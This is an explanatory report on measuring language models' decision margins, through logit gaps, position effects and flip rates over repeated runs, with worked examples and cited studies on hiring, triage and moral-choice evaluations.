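# Measuring how close a language model's decisions are: logit gaps, flip rates and human ratings

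## What a decision margin is and why averages hide close calls

A decision margin is how far a choice is from going the other way, and a decision with a small margin is a close call. This report is about the decisions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and researchers use these models to grade answers, moderate comments and compare job applicants, and millions of people ask them health questions. A model can answer two health questions in the same confident tone even though a trivial change to the prompt would reverse one answer and only new facts would reverse the other.

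### From scores to a choice

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

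Suppose a prompt describes two applicants for a job and asks for the letter A or B. If we ignore the small chance of any other token, the probabilities of A and B depend only on the difference between their logits, called the logit gap. With a gap of 2 in favour of A, A is about e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as B, or 88% against 12%. With a gap of 0.2, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. At temperature zero the program prints "A" in both cases, so a reader who sees only the letter cannot tell the close call from the clear one. Sampling a single answer hardly helps, because the reader still sees only one letter.

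### A thousand choices between two applicants

A single answer does not reveal the margin, and an average over many answers often doesn't either. The following made-up example shows why.

A model chooses one applicant from each of 1,000 pairs. In each pair, exactly one applicant has a trait that should not count, such as a degree from a famous university, and the better applicant has it half the time. In 900 pairs, one applicant is clearly better and the model picks that one. The other 100 are close calls, in which the model picks the applicant with the trait 80% of the time. For comparison, a second model does equally well on the clear pairs but picks either applicant with equal probability in the close calls.

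| | Pairs | Correct, leaning model | Correct, coin model | Wins for the trait, leaning model | Wins for the trait, coin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 900 | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| Close | 100 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 530 | 500 |

Both models are right 95% of the time. The leaning model is right in 40 of the 50 close pairs where the nominally better applicant has the trait, and in 10 of the 50 where the other applicant has it. That makes 50 in total, the same as the coin. The scores match because the trait is split evenly between the better and worse applicants. If the better applicant had the trait in 70 of the 100 close pairs, the leaning model's bias would look like skill, because it would raise the model's score to 96.2%.

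Counting how often the trait wins works slightly better than counting correct answers. The trait wins 530 of all 1,000 choices (53%) and 80 of the 100 close ones (80%), which is 30 more than half in both cases. If every choice were a fair coin toss, 30 extra wins would be 1.9 standard deviations above the average for 1,000 choices, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 6 standard deviations above it for 100.

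Published hiring audits often report average gaps of a few percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 paired postings each. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, favoured male candidates by 1.92 percentage points. The models released in 2024 or later either favoured female candidates, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, or had no clear gap. A gap of a few points could come from a slight lean on every posting or a heavy lean on the few where the candidates nearly tied, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

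A model's lean is visible in medical triage. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models how urgently patients needed care, on four levels from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department at once. On 527 clear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini chose the right level almost equally often (79% and 78%), but they mostly erred in opposite directions. Gemini's answer was too urgent in 18% of cases and not urgent enough in 2.5%, while GPT-5-mini's was too urgent in 5.5% and not urgent enough in 16.5%. Most errors across the twelve models were off by one level, which the researchers take as a sign that failures concentrate at the difficult boundaries between levels. A patient near such a boundary could well get different advice from two models with nearly the same score. Splitting the errors by direction was enough to reveal this difference because urgency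 levels are ordered. There is no such scale for applicants, so a tester has to guess which traits to check.

A pass mark can produce the same effect. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) studied models that score text in many languages. It measured how often each model ranked the better of two texts higher and how many texts each model accepted under one pass mark for all languages. Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked the pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English texts and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Raising every score in one language by the same amount doesn't change the rankings within that language, but it lifts texts just below the pass mark over it.

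### Value difference plus noise

Psychologists and economists have a standard model of choice that explains why a lean with no visible effect on clear cases can take over in close ones. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions, for instance two samples of handwriting, does not always give the same answer. He supposed that the perceived quality of each sample fluctuates around a typical value and that the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. The proportion of judgments then measures the distance between the two typical values. In his simplest case, where both fluctuate independently and by the same amount σ, the distance is

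S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂ · σ,

where x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the proportion on a normal curve. If sample 1 wins 55% of the time, the two are 0.18σ apart. An 80% share puts them 1.2σ apart, and a 99% share 3.3σ.

Economists write the same idea as a rule: choose x over y if u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where u is the value of an option and ε is random noise. When the values are equal, the choice depends only on the noise, and each option is chosen half the time. As the difference grows, it takes more noise to reverse the choice, so reversals become rare. The margin in this model is the difference in value relative to the size of the noise.

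In 1959 Duncan Luce derived a similar rule in a different way. His rule says that the chance of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of the options on offer. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) explains that, for choices between pairs, Luce's rule is the same as a value difference plus noise with a logistic distribution, a bell curve very like the normal one. Its predictions are therefore almost identical to Thurstone's. Luce's rule is also the softmax function, if the value of a token is e to the power of its logit. A language model that samples its answer at temperature 1 therefore follows the value-plus-noise model exactly in its last step, with the logit gap as the difference in value. The mathematics does not settle whether the gap also governs how the answer responds to other disturbances, such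 as a new wording.

A lean adds a constant b to the favoured option's side of the rule. With logistic noise, an 80% preference at a tie corresponds to b = ln 4, about 1.4. If one applicant is better by 5 on the same scale, the model picks that applicant 99.8% of the time when they have the favoured trait and 97.4% when the other applicant has it. The constant therefore shifts the choice by 30 percentage points at a tie but by less than 3 here. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) fits a curve of this kind to six models' decisions about whether to call an outside tool. The two sides of its scale are internal features linked to calling and to not calling. All six models were more likely to call than not when the two sides were level.

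### How well the model fits people

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, gave 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries, each pair four times and never twice in a row. In 18.8% of cases, a student did not pick the same lottery all four times. The rate was 50% for pairs classed as hard in an earlier experiment and 1.5% for those classed as easy. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, because a value scale fitted to the same choices would build in the relation being tested. Across the 37 pairs, choices were more consistent when the lotteries' estimated values were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.71).

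Some economists hold that people switch on purpose, because they prefer a mixture of the two options to either one. The same students could later ask for a mixture directly, by setting the chance of getting one lottery rather than the other at one, two or three in four. They did so in about a quarter of cases, again mostly when the lotteries were close in value. But the chances they set matched how often they had chosen each lottery before in only 15% of those cases. This counts against the idea that they had switched deliberately, even though they tended to switch and ask for mixtures on the same pairs.

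In a wide variety of tasks beyond lotteries, people choose more consistently when they have a stronger preference, according to the review in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2024). People also take longer to choose between options of similar value. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that choices are slower and harder to predict when people are unsure what the options are worth. Two pairs of options with the same difference in value can therefore have different margins.

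Closeness also predicts averages much better than single choices. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports that people choosing from a continuous range of options were more inconsistent when the choice was harder, but difficulty explained only about 1% of the trial-to-trial variance in inconsistency. In the lottery data, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find that distance in value accounts for about 5% of the variation in consistency when each student's record on each pair is counted separately. A group of close calls will therefore contain more reversals than a group of clear ones, but any one of those close calls may not reverse.

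### Scores, disturbances and other minds

With people, researchers mostly have to infer the difference in value from choices. A language model allows more direct measurement, and the three common methods measure different things.

The logit gap is calculated from the model's own scores for one wording of a prompt. Flip rates measure how often the answer changes when the question is asked again. The repeat flip rate is the share of runs of an identical prompt whose answer differs from the most common one. Other tests reword the prompt or swap the order of the options. Each test measures the effect of one kind of variation. People can also rate how evenly balanced two options are (a closeness rating) or choose between them, which gives the share of people who chose each option (the vote split). Both human measures reflect how people see the options and don't involve the model.

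The three measures may not identify the same decisions as close. In the applicant example, suppose the model favours the trait so strongly that it chooses the applicant who has it 99% of the time in pairs that recruiters consider equal. The logit gap would be large and repeated runs would almost always agree, so only the recruiters' ratings would mark these decisions as close. Human votes can also be ambiguous, because a 50–50 split can come from people who all find the options nearly equal or from two opposing groups that are each quite sure. Thurstone foresaw this problem when he warned about groups split by prejudice.

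Even within one model, a decision can have a high score and still change with the other items in the prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-4B grade a student's one-line answer to a biology question. When the answer was alone in the prompt, the model graded it "correct" with a probability of 0.97. In a batch with 24 other answers, the model graded it "partial" with a probability that rounds to 1.00, and the grade stayed "partial" when the researchers reworded the instruction. A second batch also gave "partial" and a third gave "correct". The decision looked clear each time, both by its score and by its response to rewording.

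That answer was chosen as an illustration, but such reversals were common. Across five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, reshuffling 2,000 items into new batches changed 11–22% of decisions on two tasks, grading short answers and flagging harmful comments. Yet compared with grading items one at a time, batching changed a standard measure of how well the models' rankings agree with human labels by no more than 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and Alanwar also use a statistical model to show how small shifts in scores can reverse decisions. With the threshold at the median, a change of context that contributes 1% of the variance in the underlying scores flips 4.5% of the decisions, because a small change in score is enough to move items near the threshold across it.

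Models and people can also differ on which cases are close calls. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 667 medical cases to panels of five emergency physicians, who disagreed on 217 of them. When twelve models were sampled five times on each of these cases, none came close to reproducing the spread of the physicians' judgments, and the models' answers generally varied less.

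## Reading the margin from the answer logits

Running a model five times on each case, as Linzmayer and colleagues did, gives only a rough idea of its margin. A model that picks A with a probability of 90% gives the same answer in all five runs 59% of the time. A tester can calculate the 90% from the logits of a single run. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is making sure the logits belong to the choice the tester has in mind.

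### Taking a reading

1. Fix the answer format. Give every option a short label and ask for the label alone. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, described two situations, numbered 1 and 2, and told each model to respond with only a number. Letters work too, but A is also an English word. A reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" starts with one label and chooses another, a problem that Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, call misinterpretation.

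2. Find the token where the model makes the choice. This is usually the first token of the reply, but not always. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Llama 2 chat models always began with a space and that Gemma 7B mostly began by repeating "Answer:", which pushed the label into second or third place. A few complete replies will show where the label comes. The tester can also write the opening words of the reply, such as "The correct option is:", and let the model continue from there. Such an opening is an answer stem.

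3. Add up the variants of each label. For most models, "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two ways of reading the answer in 15 models and found that the choice changed measured accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model came top. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.30 and its spaced variant 0.25, while "B" has 0.33 and its spaced variant 0.02. The unspaced tokens alone put B ahead, but the totals are 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B. (Probabilities can be added in this way and logits can't.) Also check that the labels begin with different tokens. Some models split a spaced "1" into a space and a digit, so every numbered option starts with the same space.

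4. Take the log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)). Here that is ln(0.55/0.35) = 0.45 in favour of A. With one token per label, the softmax denominators cancel and the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits.

5. Record how much probability falls outside the listed options, in this case 0.10. The gap depends only on a ratio, so it would be the same if A had 0.0055 and B 0.0035 and the model were about to write something else entirely. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, call the total inside the options the option mass and treat a median below one half as a warning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name of completeness index. It varies a great deal. When *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked instruction-tuned models to pick a number, the probability of a valid answer ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1, even after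 the study had set aside the worst cases.

### When a service returns only the top few

Anyone who runs an open model can see every logit, but commercial services return only a few log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) or none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested 710 working model services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 returned log-probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8 and the others for the top 20. Twenty is normally enough for a choice between labels, and *MORABLES* (2025) consistently found the answer labels among GPT-4o's top 20. *MORABLES* could not get log-probabilities from Claude 3.5, and Wasson and colleagues left Claude out of their 2026 study for the same reason.

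If one label is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the last token listed. Chauvin and colleagues give missing tokens this lowest listed value. If A has probability 0.90 and the last token listed has 0.001, the gap is at least ln 900 = 6.8, which is enough to class the decision as clear. Treating the missing label as impossible would make the gap infinite and any average that includes it unusable.

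The probability left over from the listed tokens sets a second upper limit on B's probability. If the listed tokens add up to 0.9995, B has at most 0.0005 and the gap is at least 7.5. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) puts this leftover probability into a single "other" category. If both labels are missing, the list contains no information about the gap, and the tester has to change the format or count answers over repeated runs.

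### From a gap to a probability

At temperature T, the program divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax function. With z for a logit and no other token in play,

P(A) = exp(z_A/T) / (exp(z_A/T) + exp(z_B/T)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_A/T) leaves

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)), where gap = z_A − z_B.

A gap of 0.5 gives A a probability of 62% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the gap has twice the effect and the probability is 73%. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), the program prints A every time. The margin is the same in all three cases, so it makes sense to measure it at temperature 1, as Wasson and colleagues did. The formula is exact when each label is a single token. When a label's total comes from several variants, the formula is only approximate at temperatures other than 1, because temperature also changes the variants' relative probabilities.

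Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. With a total of 0.95, the rule discards B as soon as A alone reaches 95%, at a logit gap of 2.9. Repeated runs would then never produce B, though the logits would still include it.

Three common ways to express closeness are the logit gap, the difference between the two probabilities, and the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is.

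| Logit gap | P(A) at temperature 1 | Probability difference | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.987 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.9999 | 0.0007 |

With two options, all three measures rank decisions by closeness in the same order, so a tester who only needs a ranking can use any of them. Their scales are very different, however. Increasing the logit gap from 5 to 10 adds only 0.013 to the probability difference, although reversing the decision with the larger gap takes a far larger disturbance if disturbances add to the logits. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, prefer logit differences because the model's calculations are linear in the logits until the final softmax.

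Entropy also doesn't show which option leads, and with three or more options it can rank decisions differently from the gap. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 have a tie for first place and an entropy of 1.20 bits. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 have a leader, ahead by 0.10, but a higher entropy of 1.57 bits.

### Separating content from position

Models often favour an option because of where it stands in the list. Suppose a prompt describes the applicant Kim first and another applicant second, and the gap is +1.5 in Kim's favour. With the order reversed, the gap for Kim is −0.5. If c is the part due to content and p is the advantage of coming first, then

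c + p = 1.5 and c − p = −0.5,

so c = 0.5 and p = 1.0. The content margin is half the sum of the two gaps and the position effect is half their difference. Kim is slightly ahead on content, but the position effect is twice as large, so whoever comes first wins.

Averaging the two probabilities instead of the gaps makes little difference here (60%, against 62% for a gap of 0.5), but it can make a large one. With gaps of +9 and −1, the content margin is 4, which corresponds to 98%, while the average probability is only 63%. The 63% is how often Kim would win if a company shuffled the applicants at random. The 98% is an estimate of how often Kim would win if position had no influence, assuming that the effects of content and position simply add up.

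If the tester swaps the applicants but not the labels, the first applicant is always A, so p also mixes any preference for the letter A with any preference for the first position. Swapping the labels too separates these preferences, but takes four prompts instead of two. Describing the same applicant twice is a useful check. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that an indifferent model without such a bias should give each label a probability of one half.

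Wasson and colleagues measured choice probabilities for 126 pairs of moral violations, presenting each pair in both orders. Each pair contrasted violations of two different principles, from a set of seven that included loyalty and fairness, and the model had to say which violation was worse. There were 21 pairs at each of six levels of severity. The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. In every model, the labels 1 and 2 together held at least 98% of the probability on average, so probability going to other tokens was not a concern.

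The researchers checked whether the choices were transitive. If a model picks X as worse than Y and Y as worse than Z, it should pick X as worse than Z. Otherwise no ranking of the principles can describe its choices. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model, set and order, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 combinations still passed when every choice also needed a probability of at least 0.9, which is a logit gap of at least 2.2. DeepSeek's answers fitted a ranking in 9 of its 12 combinations but never passed the stricter test, so each of those nine rankings depended on at least one pair with a gap below 2.2.

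Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Most of the individual choices could still have stayed the same, because swapping one neighbouring pair is enough to change a ranking of seven principles. But some changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

After Wasson and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models had clear, nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A tester should therefore calculate the content margin and position effect for each pair before averaging across pairs.

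### When the first token is not the answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues compared first-token scores with written answers in six chat models in *My Answer is C* (2024). They gave the models 414 survey questions on public issues, each with its options in ten different orders, and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each full reply. The label with the highest first-token score differed from the written answer 66% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version.

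Refusals explain part of this mismatch. The small model refused about half the questions, and a refusal has no label to match. Other replies opened with a word like "Sure", so the label scores at the first token had little connection to what came later. Telling the models to start with a single letter helped in five of the six. Showing them an example of the format often made the mismatch worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token scores of the largest Llama 2 model favoured C about 85% of the time.

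Wang, Ma and colleagues concluded that testers should look at the written answer. The follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues supports this for models whose first-token and written answers often differ. In three models where they differed in 35% to 57% of cases, typing errors, swapped words and reordered options changed the written answers less than the first-token answers. In Mistral 7B, where they differed in 10% of cases, both kinds of answer changed by about the same amount.

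The main reply to these findings is that the tester read the wrong position and that adding an answer stem fixes this. Cappelletti and colleagues measured how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid answer label on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Adding a stem raised the share from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4. A stem also forces an answer from a model that would otherwise have refused, and the gap then describes a decision the model would not have made in normal use.

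In 2026, Guo and colleagues tested the remedy on a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Qwen3-4B usually began by answering the quoted question. In one example, the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five numbers together had about 5 in a trillion. Rescaling those five probabilities to add up to 1 still produced a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance.

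A stem ("Out of 100 such readers, about") raised the median option mass above one half in all nine models tested. The Qwen3 forecasts became somewhat better than chance, but by squared error they were still slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Reading the logits at the right position therefore doesn't guarantee that the score measures what the tester wants. A low option mass also doesn't always ruin a score. In another test, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one in ten million, yet the ratio between them separated the models' right and wrong trivia answers almost as well as a reading at the right position did.

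The problem has probably shrunk for simple prompts, since Wasson and colleagues found an option mass of 98% or more in newer models. The easiest safeguard is still to generate full replies for a sample of items and report how often they match the leading label. Models that write out their reasoning before answering need separate treatment, because the reasoning may settle the choice before the label appears.

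### Models with extreme probabilities

Even a correctly placed reading can exaggerate the margin. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write long lists of numbers with given frequencies. In one task, 4 was supposed to make up 20% of the list and each of the other eight digits 10%. At each step, the researchers recorded the highest probability the model gave to any number.

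In four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and DeepSeek V3), this probability was generally above 0.9 on average, even though no digit was supposed to exceed 20%. Gu and colleagues call these D-models, for deterministic. In the other four (Mistral Small, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o), it was lower and followed the requested frequencies more closely, though it always stayed above them. They call these E-models, for exploratory.

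The finished lists were about equally accurate in both groups. A D-model put nearly all its probability on one number at each step, yet its full list contained different numbers in roughly the right proportions. A probability near 1 at one token therefore doesn't imply a strong preference for that number over the others. Writing a list is a different task from choosing between two applicants, but the same contrast appeared on 1,000 MMLU questions, where the top probability was mostly close to 1 for Qwen 2.5 and varied more for Mistral Small. Raising the temperature also flattened the D-models' probabilities less than the other group's.

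A coin toss shows the same problem in a single choice. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin, and both answered "heads" in all ten runs. Even when the prompt specified a fair coin, GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999. If "tails" got the remaining 0.001, the logit gap was about 7, although the two options should have been tied.

Instruction tuning seems to contribute to extreme token probabilities. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, but it solved about as many problems when the researchers forced it to start with its twentieth most likely token. The base model's first-token probabilities were much less extreme, and its success rate fell from 70% to 55% under the same change.

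A tester who used a fixed threshold, such as a gap below 1, would find few close calls in a D-model and many in an E-model. Ranking the items within each model avoids this. The gap is better for ranking than the probability, because probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look alike but correspond to gaps of 6.9 and 11.5. Comparing gaps across models also requires each model's noise scale, estimated in a later section.

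### Readings that drift

A commercial service can return different log-probabilities for the same prompt. Wasson and colleagues took a single reading per prompt, relying on the principle that identical prompts should give identical logits. But when Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. One cause is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects how the results are rounded. Another is that successive requests may go to different machines. Some of the reversals in the moral rankings could therefore come from near-ties that drifted between two readings.

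Providers may also change the model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change.

The remedy is to repeat each reading, perhaps ten times, and report the average gap with its standard deviation. A gap smaller than its standard deviation is best treated as a tie. Readings for the two orders of a pair should come from the same provider on the same day, or a change in the model could be mistaken for a position effect.

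### Asking the model how sure it is

Where a service returns no log-probabilities, a tester might ask the model to rate its confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen answer in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. Confidence ratings from 0 to 10 correlated only weakly with that probability, at 0.135 on average across individual questions. In instruction-tuned models, both measures tended to cluster near the top of their ranges, which leaves little variation to correlate.

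Kumaran and colleagues found internal signals in Gemma 3 27B that predicted its stated confidence well beyond what the log-probabilities explained. They interpret these signals as a richer evaluation of how good the answer is. Stated confidence may therefore help to predict errors, but it is a different quantity from the margin.

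## Counting flips when the same question is asked again

A tester can ask a model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. This works with any service, including those that return no log-probabilities. But ten answers provide much less information than one good reading of the logits, and what the count measures depends on the sampling temperature.

### Two statistics with the same name

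Suppose a model answers A in seven of ten runs and B in three. The repeat flip rate is the minority share,

1 − max(n)/N,

where N is the number of runs and max(n) is the number that gave the most common answer. Here it is 0.3. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate in this way. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, uses the same name for the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them match an A with a B, which gives 0.47.

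If each run gives A with probability p and B otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the one that gives A. At an exact tie, the true disagreement rate and the true minority share (the probability of the less likely answer) are both 50%. When A has a probability of 98%, the true minority share is 2% but the disagreement rate is 3.9%. For fairly clear decisions, the disagreement rate is therefore almost twice the minority share.

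Putting the observed share of 0.7 into 2p(1 − p) gives 0.42 instead of the 0.47 found by counting pairs, because the formula in effect compares every run with all ten runs, including itself, and a run never disagrees with itself. With N runs, the result is on average (N − 1)/N times the true rate, so multiplying by N/(N − 1) corrects it. Here 0.42 × 10/9 = 0.47. With only two runs per question, the uncorrected figure would be half the true rate on average.

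The minority share has no such simple correction. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 5–5 only about a quarter of the time, and every other split gives a minority share below one half, so the expected share for a true 50/50 decision is only 0.38. At 90/10 the bias almost disappears. Because the minority share understates closeness most for the closest decisions, the corrected disagreement rate is better for averaging over many items.

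### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

Many prompts that ask a model to compare two texts also let it declare a tie. Suppose ten runs give six As, three ties and one B. The minority share is 0.4, and 27 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, but only six of those pairs have an A and a B. Ayyagari counts every change of verdict as a flip, so a move from A to a tie counts as much as a full reversal. Reporting the A–B pairs separately (13% of all pairs here) distinguishes reversals from changes that involve a tie. With three possible outcomes, the minority share can also exceed one half, as it did on one of Yagubyan's items, where it reached 56%.

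Whether to answer is a separate decision from which answer to give. If a model refuses in five runs and answers A in the other five, it is evenly split between answering and refusing, but nothing suggests that A and B are close. The tester can report the refusal rate separately and calculate the flip rate from the runs that gave an answer, using the number of those runs as N.

Unreadable answers mostly come from formatting problems. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies hit the length limit without giving a readable verdict. The main experiment required a fixed output format, and at least 99.8% of its verdicts were readable. When engineers at the job site Indeed asked Llama 3 8B biology questions, 31% of the replies that included reasoning were misformatted, compared with 2% of the direct answers. Some benchmarks count an unreadable answer as wrong. That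 is reasonable in a test of accuracy, but in a count of flips it can make a model that formats its answers badly look undecided.

### How little ten runs reveal

Ten identical answers can still come from a fairly close decision. If the other answer has probability q, the chance of not seeing it in ten runs is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 0.26. Ten runs without a flip are therefore compatible with a true minority rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound), which corresponds to a logit gap as small as about 1 at temperature 1.

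| Runs | Highest minority rate compatible with no flips | Expected minority share at a true tie |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.46 |

When a model is exactly tied between two answers, three runs will all give the same answer a quarter of the time. To show that a logit gap is at least 5, a tester would need about 450 identical answers in a row. Repeated runs can therefore separate close calls from clear decisions, but they are of little use for ranking the clear decisions.

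The right number of runs depends on the purpose. To find the model's leading answer, Yagubyan took random subsets from a set of 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs on average, but for items with a minority share of 10% or more, even 50 were not enough. Close calls necessarily take more runs. If A has a probability of 70%, the majority of 15 runs is A 95% of the time. At 55%, reaching the same rate takes about 270 runs, and at an exact tie there is no leading answer.

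Two runs per item can be enough to estimate an average over many items. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that the share of items on which two independent runs disagree estimates the average of 2p(1 − p). That average does not show which items are close or how many there are. A disagreement rate of 18% could mean that every decision is 90/10, or that 36% are exact ties and the rest are certain. Ten runs per item would distinguish these two cases, because about 65% of items would show a flip in the first and 36% in the second.

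Runs of the same item also resemble one another, so 200 items with five runs each do not amount to 1,000 independent observations. The engineers at Indeed recommend resampling whole items, with all their runs, to calculate confidence intervals. For an average such as accuracy, k runs per item multiply the width of the interval by

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k),

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. If ρ is 0.5, five runs reduce the width to 77% of its single-run value, and no number of runs can bring it below 71%. Five times as many items would reduce it to 45%. A tester who wants an average should therefore spend most of the budget on new items, and one who wants to sort the items by closeness should spend more of it on repeats.

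Taking the majority answer for each item changes what the average measures. If each run is right 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. In Indeed's simulations with five runs per item, intervals built from majority answers almost never contained the single-run accuracy they were supposed to estimate.

### Temperature 1: sampling what the logits already show

At temperature 1, repeated runs estimate a probability that the tester could often read directly from the logits. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, compared the two methods. They asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies and buying neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while Pampers cost between 25 and 40 cents. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of 16 Pampers prices and recorded each choice and the probabilities at the token that determined it.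 They call these probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 across the options, the "model belief".

GPT-4o did not start its replies with the brand name. Some began with "I would choose" and others with a longer phrase, and the opening words affect the probabilities that come after them. Once the opening is fixed, the chance that the run ends in Pampers is exactly the probability at the deciding token. The overall chance of choosing Pampers must therefore equal the probability read from the model, averaged over all possible openings. In the data, the two curves of Pampers' market share against its price were almost indistinguishable.

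The sampled figure is much noisier because each run contributes only a 1 or a 0, where a reading might contribute 0.7. Averaged over the 16 prices, the variance between runs was 0.1109 for the choices and 0.0046 for the readings, so it takes about 24 sampled answers to match the precision of one reading. Most of the variance in the readings comes from the different openings. If the prompt makes the model answer with only a label, there is no opening, and the only variance left is the drift between readings.

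The equality holds only at temperature 1 and only if the program doesn't discard unlikely tokens. At temperature 0.5, the minority share of an 80/20 decision falls to 6%. When Sun and Zhang varied the temperature at a Pampers price of 31 cents, settings below 1 exaggerated the more popular brand's lead and settings above 1 brought the shares closer together. The average reading can also shift, because temperature affects which opening words the model writes. Temperature 1 is therefore the natural setting for estimating a margin from repeated runs.

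### Temperature zero: flips that should not happen

At temperature zero, the same drift that affects logit readings can change which token has the highest logit, even though answers should in principle never flip. A flip therefore shows that the decision is sensitive to noise in the service. This test is not possible with every model. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models enforce a default temperature and do not accept zero.

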